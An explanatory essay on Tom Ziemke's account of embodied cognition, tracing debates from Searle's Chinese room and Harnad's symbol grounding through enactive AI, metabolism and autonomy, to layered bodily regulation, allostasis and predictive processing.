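# Tom Ziemke on the living body and embodied cognition

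## What kind of body does cognition need?

Embodied cognition is the view that cognition depends on the body as well as the brain. It has been prominent in cognitive science and artificial intelligence since the mid-1980s, largely in opposition to an older view that thinking is computation and the hardware hardly matters. Its proponents agree that human minds are embodied, but they agree much less about what counts as a body and whether a robot has one in the relevant sense.

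Tom Ziemke has worked on that disagreement since the late 1990s. According to Linköping University's page *Tom Ziemke*, he has been Professor of Cognitive Systems there since 2016 and heads the Cognition & Interaction Lab. In 2016 he published *The body of knowledge* in the journal *BioSystems* (volume 148, pages 4–11). Its subtitle joins grounding and the living body, two ideas he had already brought together in papers some fifteen years earlier.

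### Symbols in a room, symbols in a robot

Grounding connects a system's internal states to the world, so that they mean something to the system itself. The words in a book have meaning only for its readers. The grounding problem is to explain how the states inside a computer or a head could, unlike those words, mean something to the system they belong to.

The best-known argument that a computer's states have the same problem comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind. Strong AI rests on functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains as the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever stuff plays those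 roles.

Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first, then a third with rules for handing certain characters back. He recognises the characters only by their shapes. The people outside call the three batches a script, a story and some questions, and call what he hands back answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the story. Since he has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

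One reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the room does not understand because it is cut off from the world. Searle heard this at Yale and named it the robot reply. It holds that a computer would understand if it were put inside a robot with a television camera to see with and arms and legs to act with, so that it could walk about and hammer nails. Searle first pointed out that this reply concedes that cognition is more than symbol manipulation, because the robot adds causal relations with the outside world. He then repeated the thought experiment with himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the legs, but he does not know this. He is still matching shapes to shapes, so he understands no more than before, and in his view the robot has no mental states at all.

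Searle attributes the difference between a Chinese speaker and the robot to biology. He says he himself understands English because he is "a certain sort of organism" whose biological structure can cause perception, action and understanding. He leaves it as an empirical question whether beings with a different chemistry, such as Martians, might also understand. But he attributes these causal powers to brains, and his argument doesn't depend on the rest of the organism.

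The psychologist Stevan Harnad accepted the argument about the room but rejected its extension to the robot. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads to more characters that the learner can't read. Some symbols must therefore get their meaning from something other than symbols, and Harnad proposed the senses. Seeing horses gives a learner analog copies of the shapes they cast on the retina, which are enough to tell one horse from another. A neural network then filters these copies down to the features that separate horses from everything else, and the name "horse" attaches to the filter's output. Once the learner has grounded "horse" and "stripes", the description "zebra = horse & stripes" grounds "zebra" too, and someone who has never seen a zebra could recognise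 one.

Harnad's problem is narrower than Searle's. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that Harnad criticized only symbolic AI and thought the problem could be solved, while Searle criticized neural networks too.

On this account, language depends on sensory and motor abilities like a robot's. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) therefore replaced the Turing Test with a "Total Turing Test". A machine passes the original test by conversing in text like a person, but to pass Harnad's version it must also do everything people do among real objects. He calls this position robotic functionalism. It holds that the mind still consists of functions, but that some of them are sensory and motor functions that symbol manipulation cannot perform.

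That last point is also why he thought Searle's argument did not work against the robot. Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, had already drawn the same conclusion for nonsymbolic models in general. Searle can take the computer's place because a program is the same whoever runs it. But turning light into signals is a physical process, not a program. If Searle leaves that job to the camera, he is no longer doing everything the system does, and if he does it himself, he sees.

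In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) called Harnad's appeal to transducers (devices such as cameras, which turn physical stimuli into signals) "ad hoc and ill motivated", because Harnad had chosen them to escape the thought experiment and not because brain research had shown that they produce cognition. Harnad replied in the same exchange that a grounded robot interacts causally with the things its symbols are about, which he thought was more than mere syntax. But he considered it undecidable whether this makes the meaning intrinsic to the robot or only gives outside observers a firmer basis for their interpretation. A robot might therefore identify every horse and zebra correctly without the words meaning anything to it.

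*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) restates, with little change, Searle's argument that putting a symbol manipulator in a body does not turn its syntax into semantics.

### Six notions of embodiment

Searle and Harnad disagreed about whether a robot's body helps, and neither said much about what a body is. Ziemke (2003) took up that question in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* and found six notions of embodiment in the literature. He discussed the fifth, organismic embodiment, at greatest length, and it developed from his earlier work.

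The loosest notion of embodiment is *structural coupling*, a term from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues tried to define it exactly. In their definition, a system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some of E's possible states can perturb X's state and some of X's can perturb E's. This does not require a physical body, so a software agent can qualify. They also give the example of a granite outcrop on the Antarctic tundra, which the wind perturbs and which perturbs the flow of air. Ziemke objects that a definition this wide does not distinguish cognitive systems from anything else.

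*Historical* embodiment adds the requirement that a system's present fit with its surroundings result from a history of interaction with them, as an animal's body results from evolution and growth. Alexander Riegler's version covers any system that has "gained competence within the environment in which it has developed". Riegler was willing to count computer programs, provided they had organised themselves and nobody had explicitly designed them.

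*Physical* embodiment excludes software by requiring a material body, but it again includes the outcrop, along with tables and chairs. Roboticists usually mean something stricter. Rodney Brooks, for example, held that an intelligent system must have sensors and actuators connecting it to the world. Ziemke considered listing this separately as "sensorimotor embodiment", but decided against it because it is hard to say exactly how sensors and motors differ from other channels of perturbation. The omission is awkward because the robot reply and Harnad's proposal both rely on a body with sensors and motors.

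Ziemke's term *organismoid* embodiment covers bodies that share at least some of the shape and sensorimotor abilities of an organism, whether or not they are alive. His simplest example is a wheeled Khepera robot that Lund, Webb and Hallam used to model how crickets approach a calling song. The robot looked nothing like a cricket, but its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears, which reduced the internal processing it needed to respond to the right sound frequencies. Cog, a humanoid robot, is at the other end of the scale. Brooks and colleagues built it because they reasoned that research on human-level cognition needs human-like machines. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory of metaphor supports the same reasoning. If the concept of grasping an idea rests on the experience of grasping objects, a robot without hands could hardly be expected to understand it. Ziemke's reservation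 is that none of this explains *why* hands and legs should matter to cognition.

*Organismic* embodiment requires a living body. A newt has it, and so does a single cell.

*Social* embodiment is to some degree a separate matter. Lawrence Barsalou and colleagues use the term for the role of postures, arm movements and facial expressions in social life, as when one person sees another's bodily state and mimics it. They were writing about human beings, so they had no need to ask what other kinds of body might do the same.

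*Are Robots Embodied?* (Ziemke, 2001) gives an earlier version of the list, which lacks social embodiment but shows how the other five kinds fit together. Physical and historical embodiment are both special cases of structural coupling, and neither contains the other. Organismoid embodiment is a special case of physical embodiment. Organismic embodiment is a special case of both organismoid and historical embodiment, because an organism has both an organism's form and a history.

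A humanoid robot such as Cog is structurally coupled to its environment, physically embodied even in the strict sense that requires sensors and motors, and organismoid by design. Whether it is historically embodied is doubtful. Ziemke notes that humans usually design artificial organismoids, while living ones necessarily have a history. A humanoid that had learned its skills in the place where it uses them might still pass Riegler's test. Ziemke left the question of whether a humanoid could be socially embodied to future research. Cog plainly lacks organismic embodiment. In 2003 Ziemke thought the technology of the time limited this kind to biological systems, but he did not rule out artificial ones, perhaps made from self-repairing materials.

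### The body as interface and the body as living system

Cog fits the first of two views of the body but not the second. On the first, the body is an interface that brings information in and carries actions out, and cognition happens in the controller between the two. On the second, the body is a living system that has to keep itself in existence, and cognition is part of how it does so.

Ziemke criticized many robotics researchers in 2001 for holding the first view while talking as if they held the second. They focused on adaptive control programs, "reducing the body to the computational control system's sensorimotor interface". In the resulting robots, sensors send signals to a controller that turns the wheels, but the parts of the body otherwise affect one another only mechanically. The old split between hardware and software remains. He concluded that the Chinese Room argument still applied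 to most robotic AI, and that robots could model embodied cognition without being embodied cognizers themselves.

In that paper, Ziemke says Searle blamed the computer's lack of understanding on the absence of causal connections between its symbols and the world. This doesn't quite fit the original, since Searle's answer to the robot reply was that adding such connections would not help. They reach a similar conclusion about robots for different reasons. Searle argues that a robot lacks the causal powers of a brain, while Ziemke argues that it lacks a body with needs of its own, so only a designer or an observer can judge whether it is doing well.

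The second view draws on two concepts from biology, homeostasis and autopoiesis. Homeostasis is regulation that keeps internal variables, such as temperature, within viable bounds, as a thermostat does for a room. Autopoiesis, Maturana and Varela's term, is the continuous production by a system, such as a cell, of its own components. They treated it as a special case of homeostasis in which the system holds its own organisation constant. That organisation is the network of processes that produces the components, which in turn sustain the network. Cars and robots are instead "allopoietic", meaning that their parts come from processes outside them and that they work to produce something other than themselves.

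The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had made much the same distinction decades earlier by comparing a watch with a newt. A watchmaker makes the hands, springs and cogs first, then fits them together around a centre. A newt starts as one cell, grows its organs outward from it, and is a viable whole at every stage.

This contrast is separate from another in Ziemke's work, about how much of cognition depends on the body. In *Embodied AI as Science*, Ziemke recalls a workshop at Dagstuhl in Germany where one speaker argued that even mathematics rests on bodily experience. Immediately afterwards, another participant said that an air traffic controller's work was situated but not embodied. The claims contradict each other, but nobody objected to either. Ziemke placed robotic functionalism on the moderate side of this divide, as the view that the body grounds representations while thought itself can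 remain computation. This is a little unfair to Harnad, whose 1990 model has no self-contained symbolic level, because the sensory representations constrain how the symbols combine. The other side holds that all cognition is body-based, and Ziemke wrote that it was "hardly a secret" that he favoured this side.

But someone could hold that all thought is body-based and still care only about sensing and moving. Lakoff's metaphors depend on having hands, but the theory as Ziemke presents it doesn't require the hands to be alive. In the same paper, he classes the idea that abstract thought shares neural circuits with perception and movement as organismoid embodiment, and reserves organismic embodiment for what depends on a body's self-producing organisation. He also states the organismic claim more cautiously than in 2003, when it was that cognition belongs only to living things. Here the claim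 is that "at least some aspects of mind", such as selfhood and conscious experience, depend on autopoiesis. This is easier to defend, because a robot could then have some cognitive abilities without being a counterexample.

Ziemke himself saw the main weakness of the organismic notion. It includes every living thing, so a bacterium qualifies but the robot Cog does not, and by equating life with cognition it "simply dodges the question" of what makes the cognition of humans and other higher animals interesting. Anyone who grounds cognition in the living body therefore has to explain which of the processes that keep a body alive matter for thinking. In his later work, Ziemke looks for them in the layers of regulation that run from metabolism up to feeling and action.

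## The philosophical argument that sensors and motors are not enough

Ziemke worked with Tom Froese, then at the University of Sussex, to explain why staying alive might have something to do with meaning. In *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), they argued against the idea that robots had already solved the grounding problem. They wrote within the enactive approach, a tradition Varela helped to found, which treats cognition as the activity of a self-maintaining body.

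These robots have a closed sensorimotor loop, in which a robot's actions change what its sensors pick up, and that changes what it does next. Such a robot doesn't need to keep an internal description of the world up to date, because it can look again. The roboticist Rolf Pfeifer concluded that for these machines symbol grounding is "really not an issue", since sensorimotor coordination grounds everything they do. Froese and Ziemke agree that the loop is necessary. Following the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, they deny that it is enough, because the features of a situation that guide the robot may still matter only to the people who built it or are watching it.

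The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was more pessimistic. He thought that things could matter to a machine as they matter to us only if it had "a model of a body very much like ours", and that nobody had a chance of building one. Froese and Ziemke reply that even a perfect copy of the human body would be no use to them, because it wouldn't explain *why* having that body makes things matter. They look instead for the minimum a system needs to have its own point of view, so their examples are thermostats and bacteria rather than humanoids.

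### Whose goal is it?

The computer scientist Stan Franklin wrote that any autonomous agent, human or thermostat, has "a single, overriding concern", namely what to do next. A thermostat behaves as if it had such a concern, comparing the room's temperature with a set point and switching the heating on or off to close the gap. But somebody chose the set point. If they turn the dial from 20 degrees to 12, the thermostat will maintain 12 just as reliably, and it will be no better or worse off. In Froese and Ziemke's terms, its goal is extrinsic because it comes from the designer or user, whereas a system generates its intrinsic goals itself. An observer can't tell from behaviour alone which kind of goal a system has.

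Froese and Ziemke argue that building motives into a robot does not solve the problem. Domenico Parisi gives the example of a robot whose controller receives two extra inputs, one for hunger and one for thirst. The robot acts differently when these inputs change, but Froese and Ziemke call it a metaphor to say that it drinks because it wants to stop being thirsty. In their view, the designer has made the route from sensors to motors more complicated and labelled one part of it "thirst". They make the same objection to the "value systems" that Pfeifer recommended, which give a robot feedback on its own actions.

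The example alone proves less than it seems to, because thirst also reaches an animal's brain as a signal, which a sceptic could call one more input. The difference has to be that the animal's signal reflects a bodily need. An animal that ignores its thirst for long enough dies, but nothing has to happen to a robot whose thirst input stays at its maximum.

### Jonas on metabolism

Froese and Ziemke take their account of this difference from the philosopher Hans Jonas. Jonas considered a torpedo that steers towards its target and asked whether perception and movement are enough for purposive action. He answered that a centre of "concern" has to come between them. A feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, but an organism, he wrote, "has to keep going, because to be going is its very existence".

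Through metabolism, a living thing constantly replaces the matter it consists of, so its form depends on a continuing flow of matter but not on any particular matter. Jonas called this "needful freedom". If the flow stops, the organism dies, even though all its matter is still in place. A robot's identity, by contrast, lies in the present arrangement of its parts. When its battery runs out, it is still the same robot and will work again once recharged. Because an organism can fail to keep itself going, events can be good or bad for it regardless of what an observer thinks of them.

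In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) use a phone to argue that sensors and motors are not enough. Its warnings can become increasingly urgent as the battery drains, but if nobody charges it today, it will work just as well when charged tomorrow. They add that nobody could train a computer by giving it electricity only when it behaved well, because a computer is not organised to act to obtain energy. Being perishable is not enough either, since whirlpools and soufflés fall apart but do nothing to prevent it.

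Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that Jonas's argument has a gap. It doesn't follow logically, from the fact that a system has to work in order to exist, that it has a meaningful perspective on the world. They don't claim to have explained why there is anything it is like to be such a system, and they ask readers to judge the idea by how coherent a theory it makes possible. This is a large concession, because a critic could accept everything Jonas says about metabolism and still decline to attribute concern, as he does, to anything that keeps itself in existence by constant regeneration. The critic would be left with the weaker but still useful claim that what keeps an organism going doesn't depend on anybody's choice of set point.

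### Two requirements

Froese and Ziemke make Jonas's idea more precise by restating it as two requirements. One is constitutive autonomy, a system's capacity to generate and sustain its own identity under conditions that tend to destroy it. In a cell, the metabolic network builds the membrane, and the membrane stops the network's chemicals from drifting apart. Neither would last without the other, and together they separate the cell from its surroundings. Autopoiesis is the biochemical form of this organisation. Varela also applied the wider notion to nervous, immune and even social systems.

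Froese and Ziemke hold that constitutive autonomy is necessary for intrinsic goals, because a goal can belong to a system only if the system itself maintains the identity that the goal serves. But constitutive autonomy has no degrees, since a system either sustains itself or has ceased to exist. By this standard alone, everything short of destruction would be equally good for the system, so a starving cell would be doing as well as a well-fed one. Destruction wouldn't be bad for the system either, because the system would no longer exist.

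The other requirement, adaptivity, comes from Di Paolo. The states in which a system can survive make up its "viability set", and adaptivity is the capacity to detect that it is nearing the edge of that set and act to move away. The system can detect this by how hard its own regulation is working, without an independent view of the outside world. For an adaptive system, some conditions are worse than others even before any is fatal. This is why Froese and Ziemke call adaptivity necessary for sense-making, a system's evaluation of events by what they mean for its own continued existence. Adaptivity isn't enough without constitutive autonomy, because an engineer can build a robot that regulates itself to stay within limits the engineer chose, in which case the engineer has decided what counts as better or worse.

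Many bacteria swim up chemical gradients towards food. Di Paolo and Thompson report in *The Enactive Approach* that this behaviour often depends on the cell's metabolism, although researchers assumed for decades that bacteria did it whether or not they were hungry. In some species, a chemical that resembles food and excites the same kind of sensor does not attract the bacterium if the cell cannot metabolise it. What a substance does for these bacteria helps determine how they respond to it, whereas the "thirst" input in Parisi's robot has its effect whatever the state of the machine. The finding shows that metabolism can shape behaviour as well as power it, but it doesn't close the gap in Jonas's argument.

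Froese and Ziemke do not claim that the two requirements are sufficient for intentional agency. They expected to add others as the enactive approach took on emotion, goals and social life. Yet the same paper adapts a five-step argument from the philosopher Evan Thompson that begins by equating life with constitutive autonomy plus adaptivity and ends by equating sense-making with cognition. This implies that every living thing is cognitive. The two positions are compatible only if "cognition" here means the minimal capacity that a bacterium has and "intentional agency" means something more. The weakness Ziemke had seen in 2003 remains, because neither requirement distinguishes a person from a bacterium.

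### The robot on the table

Paul Bourgine and John Stewart argued in 2004 that life and cognition do not always occur together. They called a system cognitive if its sensations trigger its actions in a way that satisfies a "viability constraint". Their example was an imaginary robot that must keep moving around a table without falling off. If it manages this, it is cognitive by their definition, though it is plainly not alive.

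Bourgine and Stewart also offered an example of the reverse, a mathematical model of a very simple cell. Raw material diffuses in through a membrane, whose inner surface helps turn it into repair material. Pieces of the membrane decay and leave holes, which the repair material fills when it happens to run into them. The model cell maintains itself, but they saw nothing in it that they could call sensing or acting. They concluded that autopoiesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for cognition.

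Froese and Ziemke object to the robot example. They largely accept the cell example, and use the cell themselves to illustrate constitutive autonomy without adaptivity. Suppose the experimenter adds a rule that the robot must stay on one side of the table. By the definition, the robot is cognitive as long as it stays there and stops being cognitive when it crosses the middle. But crossing the middle matters only to the experimenter, and the original constraints also came from outside the robot. The rule against stopping may be the clearest example, since a robot parked in the middle of the table would probably last longer than one that kept moving.

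Froese and Ziemke also object to Bourgine and Stewart's definition of an action as any interaction that changes the system's surroundings or its relation to them. A draught that pushes the robot across the table changes that relation, but the definition gives no way to tell whether the robot or the draught was the agent. Froese and Ziemke argue that a system acts only when it regulates its own exchanges with the world. It needs its own identity as the basis for that regulation, so they conclude that sense-making requires constitutive autonomy as well as adaptivity.

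This reply works if cognition is supposed to include meaning for the system. Bourgine and Stewart left "viability constraint" vague on purpose, so that people could extend it metaphorically to things that aren't alive. Bourgine (2010) kept the definition and repeated that a system can be cognitive without being autopoietic, or autopoietic without being cognitive. He can still hold this despite the table if by "cognitive" he means only that sensing guides action within certain limits. To that extent, the two sides mean different things by "cognitive". But a robot can satisfy Bourgine's definition and still have the grounding problem.

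A harder objection is that if goals from outside don't count, an animal's goals look suspect too, because natural selection shaped them. Froese and Ziemke note that mainstream biology treats all talk of purposive behaviour as shorthand for causes of this kind. They answer, following Jonas, that this view refutes itself, because if nobody really acts for reasons, nobody can have a reason to accept it. This answer is weak, because explaining where reasons came from doesn't abolish them. A better answer follows from their own definition of constitutive autonomy, which depends on how a system works now, whatever its history. An evolved animal can therefore have it, while a robot controller produced by an evolutionary algorithm lacks it.

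Language models have made the choice of definition harder. *Sense-Making Reconsidered* argues that enactive theorists must accept either that these models are sense-makers despite lacking biological bodies, or that their kind of linguistic competence never required sense-making. The second option leaves the argument about thermostats intact but weakens the case for equating sense-making with cognition, unless using language well is not a cognitive ability. Froese and Ziemke had already allowed that symbolic computation might be a narrow, specialised form of cognition, and accepted that enactivists still had to show how it arises from the simpler activities of living things.

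### Does it have to be biochemistry?

Froese and Ziemke derive their first design principle for artificial intelligence from constitutive autonomy: a system must be able to generate its own identity "at some level of description". This rules out explicit design, so an engineer has to set up conditions in which an agent will form. They think it also rules out artificial evolution as roboticists practise it, because an evolutionary algorithm needs individuals to select from, and the programmer has to specify these at least roughly. They called this the "hard problem" of enactive AI, and in 2009 nobody had made an artificial system that met both requirements.

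The principle doesn't mention cells. Froese and Ziemke treat metabolism as one case of a more general organisation, and they set aside the question of whether metabolism itself is required. Their discussion of EcoBot-II, a robot powered by fuel cells in which living microbes break down biomass, shows why this is hard to settle. The robot doesn't produce itself, so they deny that it has a metabolism in the sense that an organism does. But if it could forage well enough to feed the microbes that power its foraging, each process would depend on the other, and they suggest that the autonomous system might then be this pattern of activity rather than the machine.

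That suggestion complicates the claim that a robot remains the same robot when somebody switches it off. The machine remains but its pattern of activity has ended, just as an animal's matter remains for a while after the animal dies. The contrast between robots and animals therefore depends partly on what an observer counts as the system. The two still differ in that the robot's activity never held its parts together, so the parts are still there when the power returns.

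Di Paolo and Thompson propose a procedure that depends less on the observer's judgment. A scientist intervenes on a number of processes and draws an arrow from one to another whenever stopping the first also stops the second. If some of the processes form a network in which each has an arrow from another member and an arrow to another member, that network is "operationally closed". Sunlight can therefore be indispensable to a plant without being part of it. An operationally closed network is autonomous if it is also precarious, meaning that each process would stop without the network's support, whatever help it was getting from outside. The procedure does not refer to chemistry, and Di Paolo and Thompson say explicitly that a body in this sense need not consist only of biochemical processes.

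They are more doubtful about software. A programmer can write a function that makes simulated parts decay, but in a truly autonomous system, whatever performed that function could itself break down. They compare a model of an autonomous system to a model of a river, which isn't a river, and think that fully capturing autonomy may require a material system.

Beaulieu and Kriegman are more permissive. They think even a program that cannot move could count as more embodied than a robot that walks and talks, provided it takes part in maintaining and redesigning itself. One of their examples comes from the cybernetician Gordon Pask, who grew metal circuits in a chemical solution in the 1950s. He supplied energy only for those that showed some response to sound, and the circuits developed a sensitivity to vibration that nobody had designed. Their persistence depended on what they could detect,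 even though they weren't alive. But Pask decided that the energy supply would depend on responding to sound, so by the standard Froese and Ziemke apply to the table robot, the goal was his.

*From Maps to Metabolism* argues against computationalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for a mind. It is about consciousness, whereas Froese and Ziemke wrote about meaning and agency. One example is an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes AND if 5 volts stands for "true", but OR if 0 volts does. What it computes therefore depends on an interpreter, much as the thermostat's goal depends on whoever sets the dial. The paper concludes that computation cannot be what makes a system conscious, and that consciousness requires a self-maintaining organisation like that of metabolism.

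Living parts alone do not supply this organisation. The paper describes a mobile robot controlled by a culture of rat neurons, which received signals from the robot's sensors and sent commands back. The neurons were alive and active, but the paper reports no sign of independent agency and attributes this to their separation from the body that gave their activity its significance. The example illustrates the argument but does little to confirm it, because the paper also holds that a system could behave exactly like a mouse and have no inner life.

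The neuroscientist Ryota Kanai has a good reply to the point about the gate: "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." Voltages affect other voltages whatever we call them, so consciousness might depend on this causal organisation and not on the labels. *From Maps to Metabolism* answers that "the right causal organisation" is still an abstract category, and that someone has to decide which systems belong to it. But "self-maintaining metabolic organisation" is a category too, so the same objection applies to the paper's own proposal. The paper also argues that two systems could share a causal organisation even if only one of them had anything at stake. This is hard to reconcile with Froese and Ziemke's account, in which having something at stake is a matter of how a system's processes produce and sustain one another. Although the paper defends the importance of metabolism, it allows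 that a non-biological system with the right physical dynamics could be conscious.

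## The physiological case for bodily regulation

Ziemke turned to bodily regulation to explain what a person's mind has that a bacterium lacks. He argues that bodies regulate themselves in layers, and that each further layer makes more complex behaviour possible. *Embodied cognition and circular causality* (Vernon, Lowe and colleagues, 2015), which Ziemke co-wrote, connects this idea to an account of how events come to have value.

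Like Jonas, they start from the fact that an organism has to keep itself going, and they add that stronger forces around it can easily damage it. Constitutive autonomy covers maintenance and repair, but the organism also has to act on its surroundings to secure the conditions for these to continue.

Vernon and colleagues argue that events have no value in themselves. They are "just the stuff that happens to the agent" until they support or threaten its survival. A frost is bad for a mouse that can't get warm, but neither good nor bad for a stone. Affect, a broad term for emotions and feelings, conveys this value to the animal. The cold feels unpleasant, so the mouse looks for shelter.

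Regulation could ground cognition because, if what the mouse perceives bears on variables it has to keep within bounds, its perceptions have meaning for the mouse without an observer having to supply it. Vernon and colleagues accept that perception and action form a sensorimotor loop, but they think the link between the two starts inside the body, because both serve to keep the animal's internal state viable.

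Affect is a fallible guide to survival, though. A drug can feel good to someone it is slowly killing, and people care about many things that make no difference to whether they live. The account therefore needs to explain whether an event gets its meaning from its actual effect on survival or from how it feels.

### Layers of regulation

The layers come from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who ranked the body's ways of regulating itself. Metabolic regulation and simple reflexes are at the bottom, drives and motives are above them, and emotions and feelings are at the top. Damasio counted them all as homeostasis because they all help keep the body's interior in the range where the body survives and works well.

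In *On the Role of Emotion in Embodied Cognitive Architectures*, Ziemke and Lowe (2009) built on this ranking, arguing that bodily regulation grounds emotion and emotion in turn organises behaviour and thought. Their scheme pairs what goes on inside an agent with what it can do, and an imaginary rat can illustrate the pairs.

At the lowest level, metabolism keeps the rat's chemistry within the range it needs to survive. At the next level, which is reactive, a stimulus triggers a response more or less directly, as when the rat draws back from a bitter taste or moves towards a sweet one. Ziemke and Lowe match this level to approach and avoidance.

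The next level up is associative learning, which allows prediction. If a cat once surprised the rat in a certain corner, the corner alone now makes the rat's heart race, and this bodily reaction changes what the rat does next. Ziemke and Lowe call this influence "somatic modulation" and match this level to sequences of behaviour, such as taking a longer route to the food.

The highest level adds interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, and internal simulation, in which an agent tries out an action before performing it. A rat with these abilities could compare two routes by how it would feel after each. Behaviour at this level is "multi-sequenced", meaning that the agent can handle several sequences of actions. In an earlier version of the scheme, published by Morse and colleagues in 2008, each level loosens the connection between stimulus and response, which gives the agent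 more room to appraise its situation. This helps explain why behaviour grows more complex at higher levels.

The scheme partly answers Ziemke's worry about treating a bacterium and a person alike. Both regulate themselves, but only the person does so by imagining what would happen next. This difference comes from learning and simulation, which any theory of cognition would include. The scheme's distinctive claim is that emotion produces them. Vernon and colleagues write that levels of cognitive function are "associated with, and are brought about by" levels of emotion. The second claim is much stronger than the first, since an animal that simulates its actions may also have feelings that don't make the simulation possible. The scheme doesn't settle this, because it describes the main features of an architecture without a detailed design of the parts or how they interact.

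### Acting before the error

Vernon and colleagues describe homeostasis as correcting errors that have already arisen. Allostasis is regulation that anticipates needs and prepares for them before an error occurs. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the term in 1988, and Sterling sums up the idea as "stability through change".

Whether an agent anticipates its energy needs or waits until its energy is low can determine whether it survives. In an example with invented numbers, an agent dies if its energy falls below 2 units, and reaching food uses 4. If it sets out with 5 units, its energy will fall to 1 and it will die. If it anticipates the energy it will use and sets out with 7, it will arrive with 3 and can eat. In general, an agent with energy E can safely make a journey that requires c units only if E − c ≥ 2, so this agent has to leave with at least 6.

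An agent could also survive this case without anticipating anything, by following a fixed rule to look for food whenever its energy drops to 7. The rule fails when the distance to food changes. If the nearest food takes 8 units of energy to reach, the agent has to leave with at least 10, and an agent that waits for 7 will die. To adjust its threshold, the agent has to use what it sees or remembers to estimate how much energy the journey will take. Regulating its energy therefore depends on knowing something about the world, and the agent itself may die if its estimate is too low.

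This is the account's best reason for expecting regulation and cognition to occur together. However, the same inequality holds for a battery-powered delivery robot, so it explains why a regulator would need to predict but doesn't show that the regulator has to be alive.

Sterling draws his examples from physiology. The brain raises the blood flow to some of its regions before any error signal arrives. It also monitors many internal and external conditions at once and sets priorities among them, which takes more central control than a collection of separate feedback loops. Planning can override a signal that something is out of balance if the organism has learned that it will soon need its resources for something else. Vernon and colleagues see a close parallel with cognition, which also prepares for what has not yet happened. The 2009 scheme described only homeostatic processes, and they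 proposed adding allostatic ones.

Ziemke published *The body of knowledge* in 2016. The psychiatrist Thomas Fuchs cites it in *The Circularity of the Embodied Mind* (2020) when he argues that a living body is more than a device for sensory input and motor output, since otherwise nothing would distinguish it from the robot bodies of embodied AI. This account of the paper's position relies on that one sentence by Fuchs, not on the paper itself.

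Judging by Fuchs's evidence, the paper continues Ziemke's criticism of 2001. The positive side of the argument had changed, because by 2015 Ziemke and his colleagues had named the kinds of regulation that might make a living body matter for cognition. Fuchs develops a similar view, that the constant exchange between brain and body produces a basic feeling of being alive, and that an animal's dealings with the world rest on this feeling. He cites Vernon and colleagues, along with Sterling, for the idea of allostasis, but he doesn't attribute his claim about the feeling of being alive to Ziemke.

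### Does the body have set points?

The contrast between homeostasis and allostasis assumes that homeostasis works like a thermostat. In *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, Bechtel and Bich (2024) trace this picture to the cyberneticists, who studied control in machines and animals in the mid-twentieth century. The physiologist Walter Cannon, who coined the word "homeostasis" in the 1920s, meant something broader by it.

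In 1965 the physiologist Hammel expressed the thermostat picture as a formula for body temperature:

R − R₀ = α(T − S)

T is the measured temperature and S is the set point. R is the body's metabolic level and R₀ is its basal level, so the left side is the body's response. The response is proportional to the error, and α determines how strong it is.

Critics of this picture object that set points move. People with a fever shiver and pile on blankets to hold a higher temperature than usual, which may make the body less hospitable to the infection. Set points also move in advance, as daily rhythms prepare an animal for changes that haven't happened yet. Some responses require new proteins, so an animal that waited until it had departed from its set point would respond too late. A more radical objection is that there may be no set point at all. Andrej Romanovsky argued that the brain region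 Hammel had identified as the body's thermostat doesn't compare the temperature with a stored value. In his view, several independent processes each warm or cool the body, and its temperature settles where they balance.

Bechtel and Bich think Cannon's original concept can accommodate all of this. He chose the prefix "homeo", meaning similar, over "homo", meaning the same, because he expected some variation. He gave the normal range of human body temperature as 36.3 to 37.3 °C and was mainly interested in what happens far outside it. At 42 or 43 °C, for example, proteins in the nerve cells begin to coagulate. Claude Bernard, whose work inspired Cannon, also cared about constancy because it kept an animal able to carry on its activities. If homeostasis means staying able to do so by whatever method, allostasis is one way of achieving it, not an alternative.

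Vernon and colleagues use both concepts without choosing between them. They adopt Damasio's broad definition in describing the layers of regulation, but treat homeostasis as simple feedback when they introduce allostasis. Correcting this would do little harm to their argument, which requires only that bodies stay viable. It might even help, because if Romanovsky is right, an animal's temperature regulation, unlike a thermostat, has no setting that anyone could adjust. Bechtel and Bich add that Hans Jonas had criticised the cyberneticists in 1953 for looking only at the feedback mechanism and ignoring the larger system that gives it its goal, which in biology is the organism.

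### Predicting the body

Anil Seth (2015), in *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, accounts for many of the same facts with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and tries to reduce the difference between the two, either by revising the prediction or by acting to change the signal. Researchers had mostly applied the theory to vision, but Seth thinks it may suit interoception better, because an unexpected sight is often harmless and sometimes useful, whereas an unexpected level of oxygen in the blood is probably harmful.

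Seth's main example is a fall in blood sugar. The brain expects the level to be stable, so the fall produces a prediction error. The brain revises its estimate of the body's state, and the person feels hungry. But the brain doesn't expect hunger to last either, so the hunger produces another error. In response, the body can burn some of its fat, or the person can find something sweet to eat. Which happens depends on how much weight the brain gives each error and whether food is within reach.

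On this theory, a feeling is the brain's best guess about what is causing the signals from inside the body. Seth uses this idea to explain why feelings sometimes mislead. He suggests that people with an addiction have very strong expectations about their internal state and act to fulfil those expectations, even when this overrides the expectations that protect the body. Vernon and colleagues offer no comparable explanation, although they cite Seth's work with approval. Both accounts hold that perception exists to help regulate the body rather than to build a picture of the world for its own sake.

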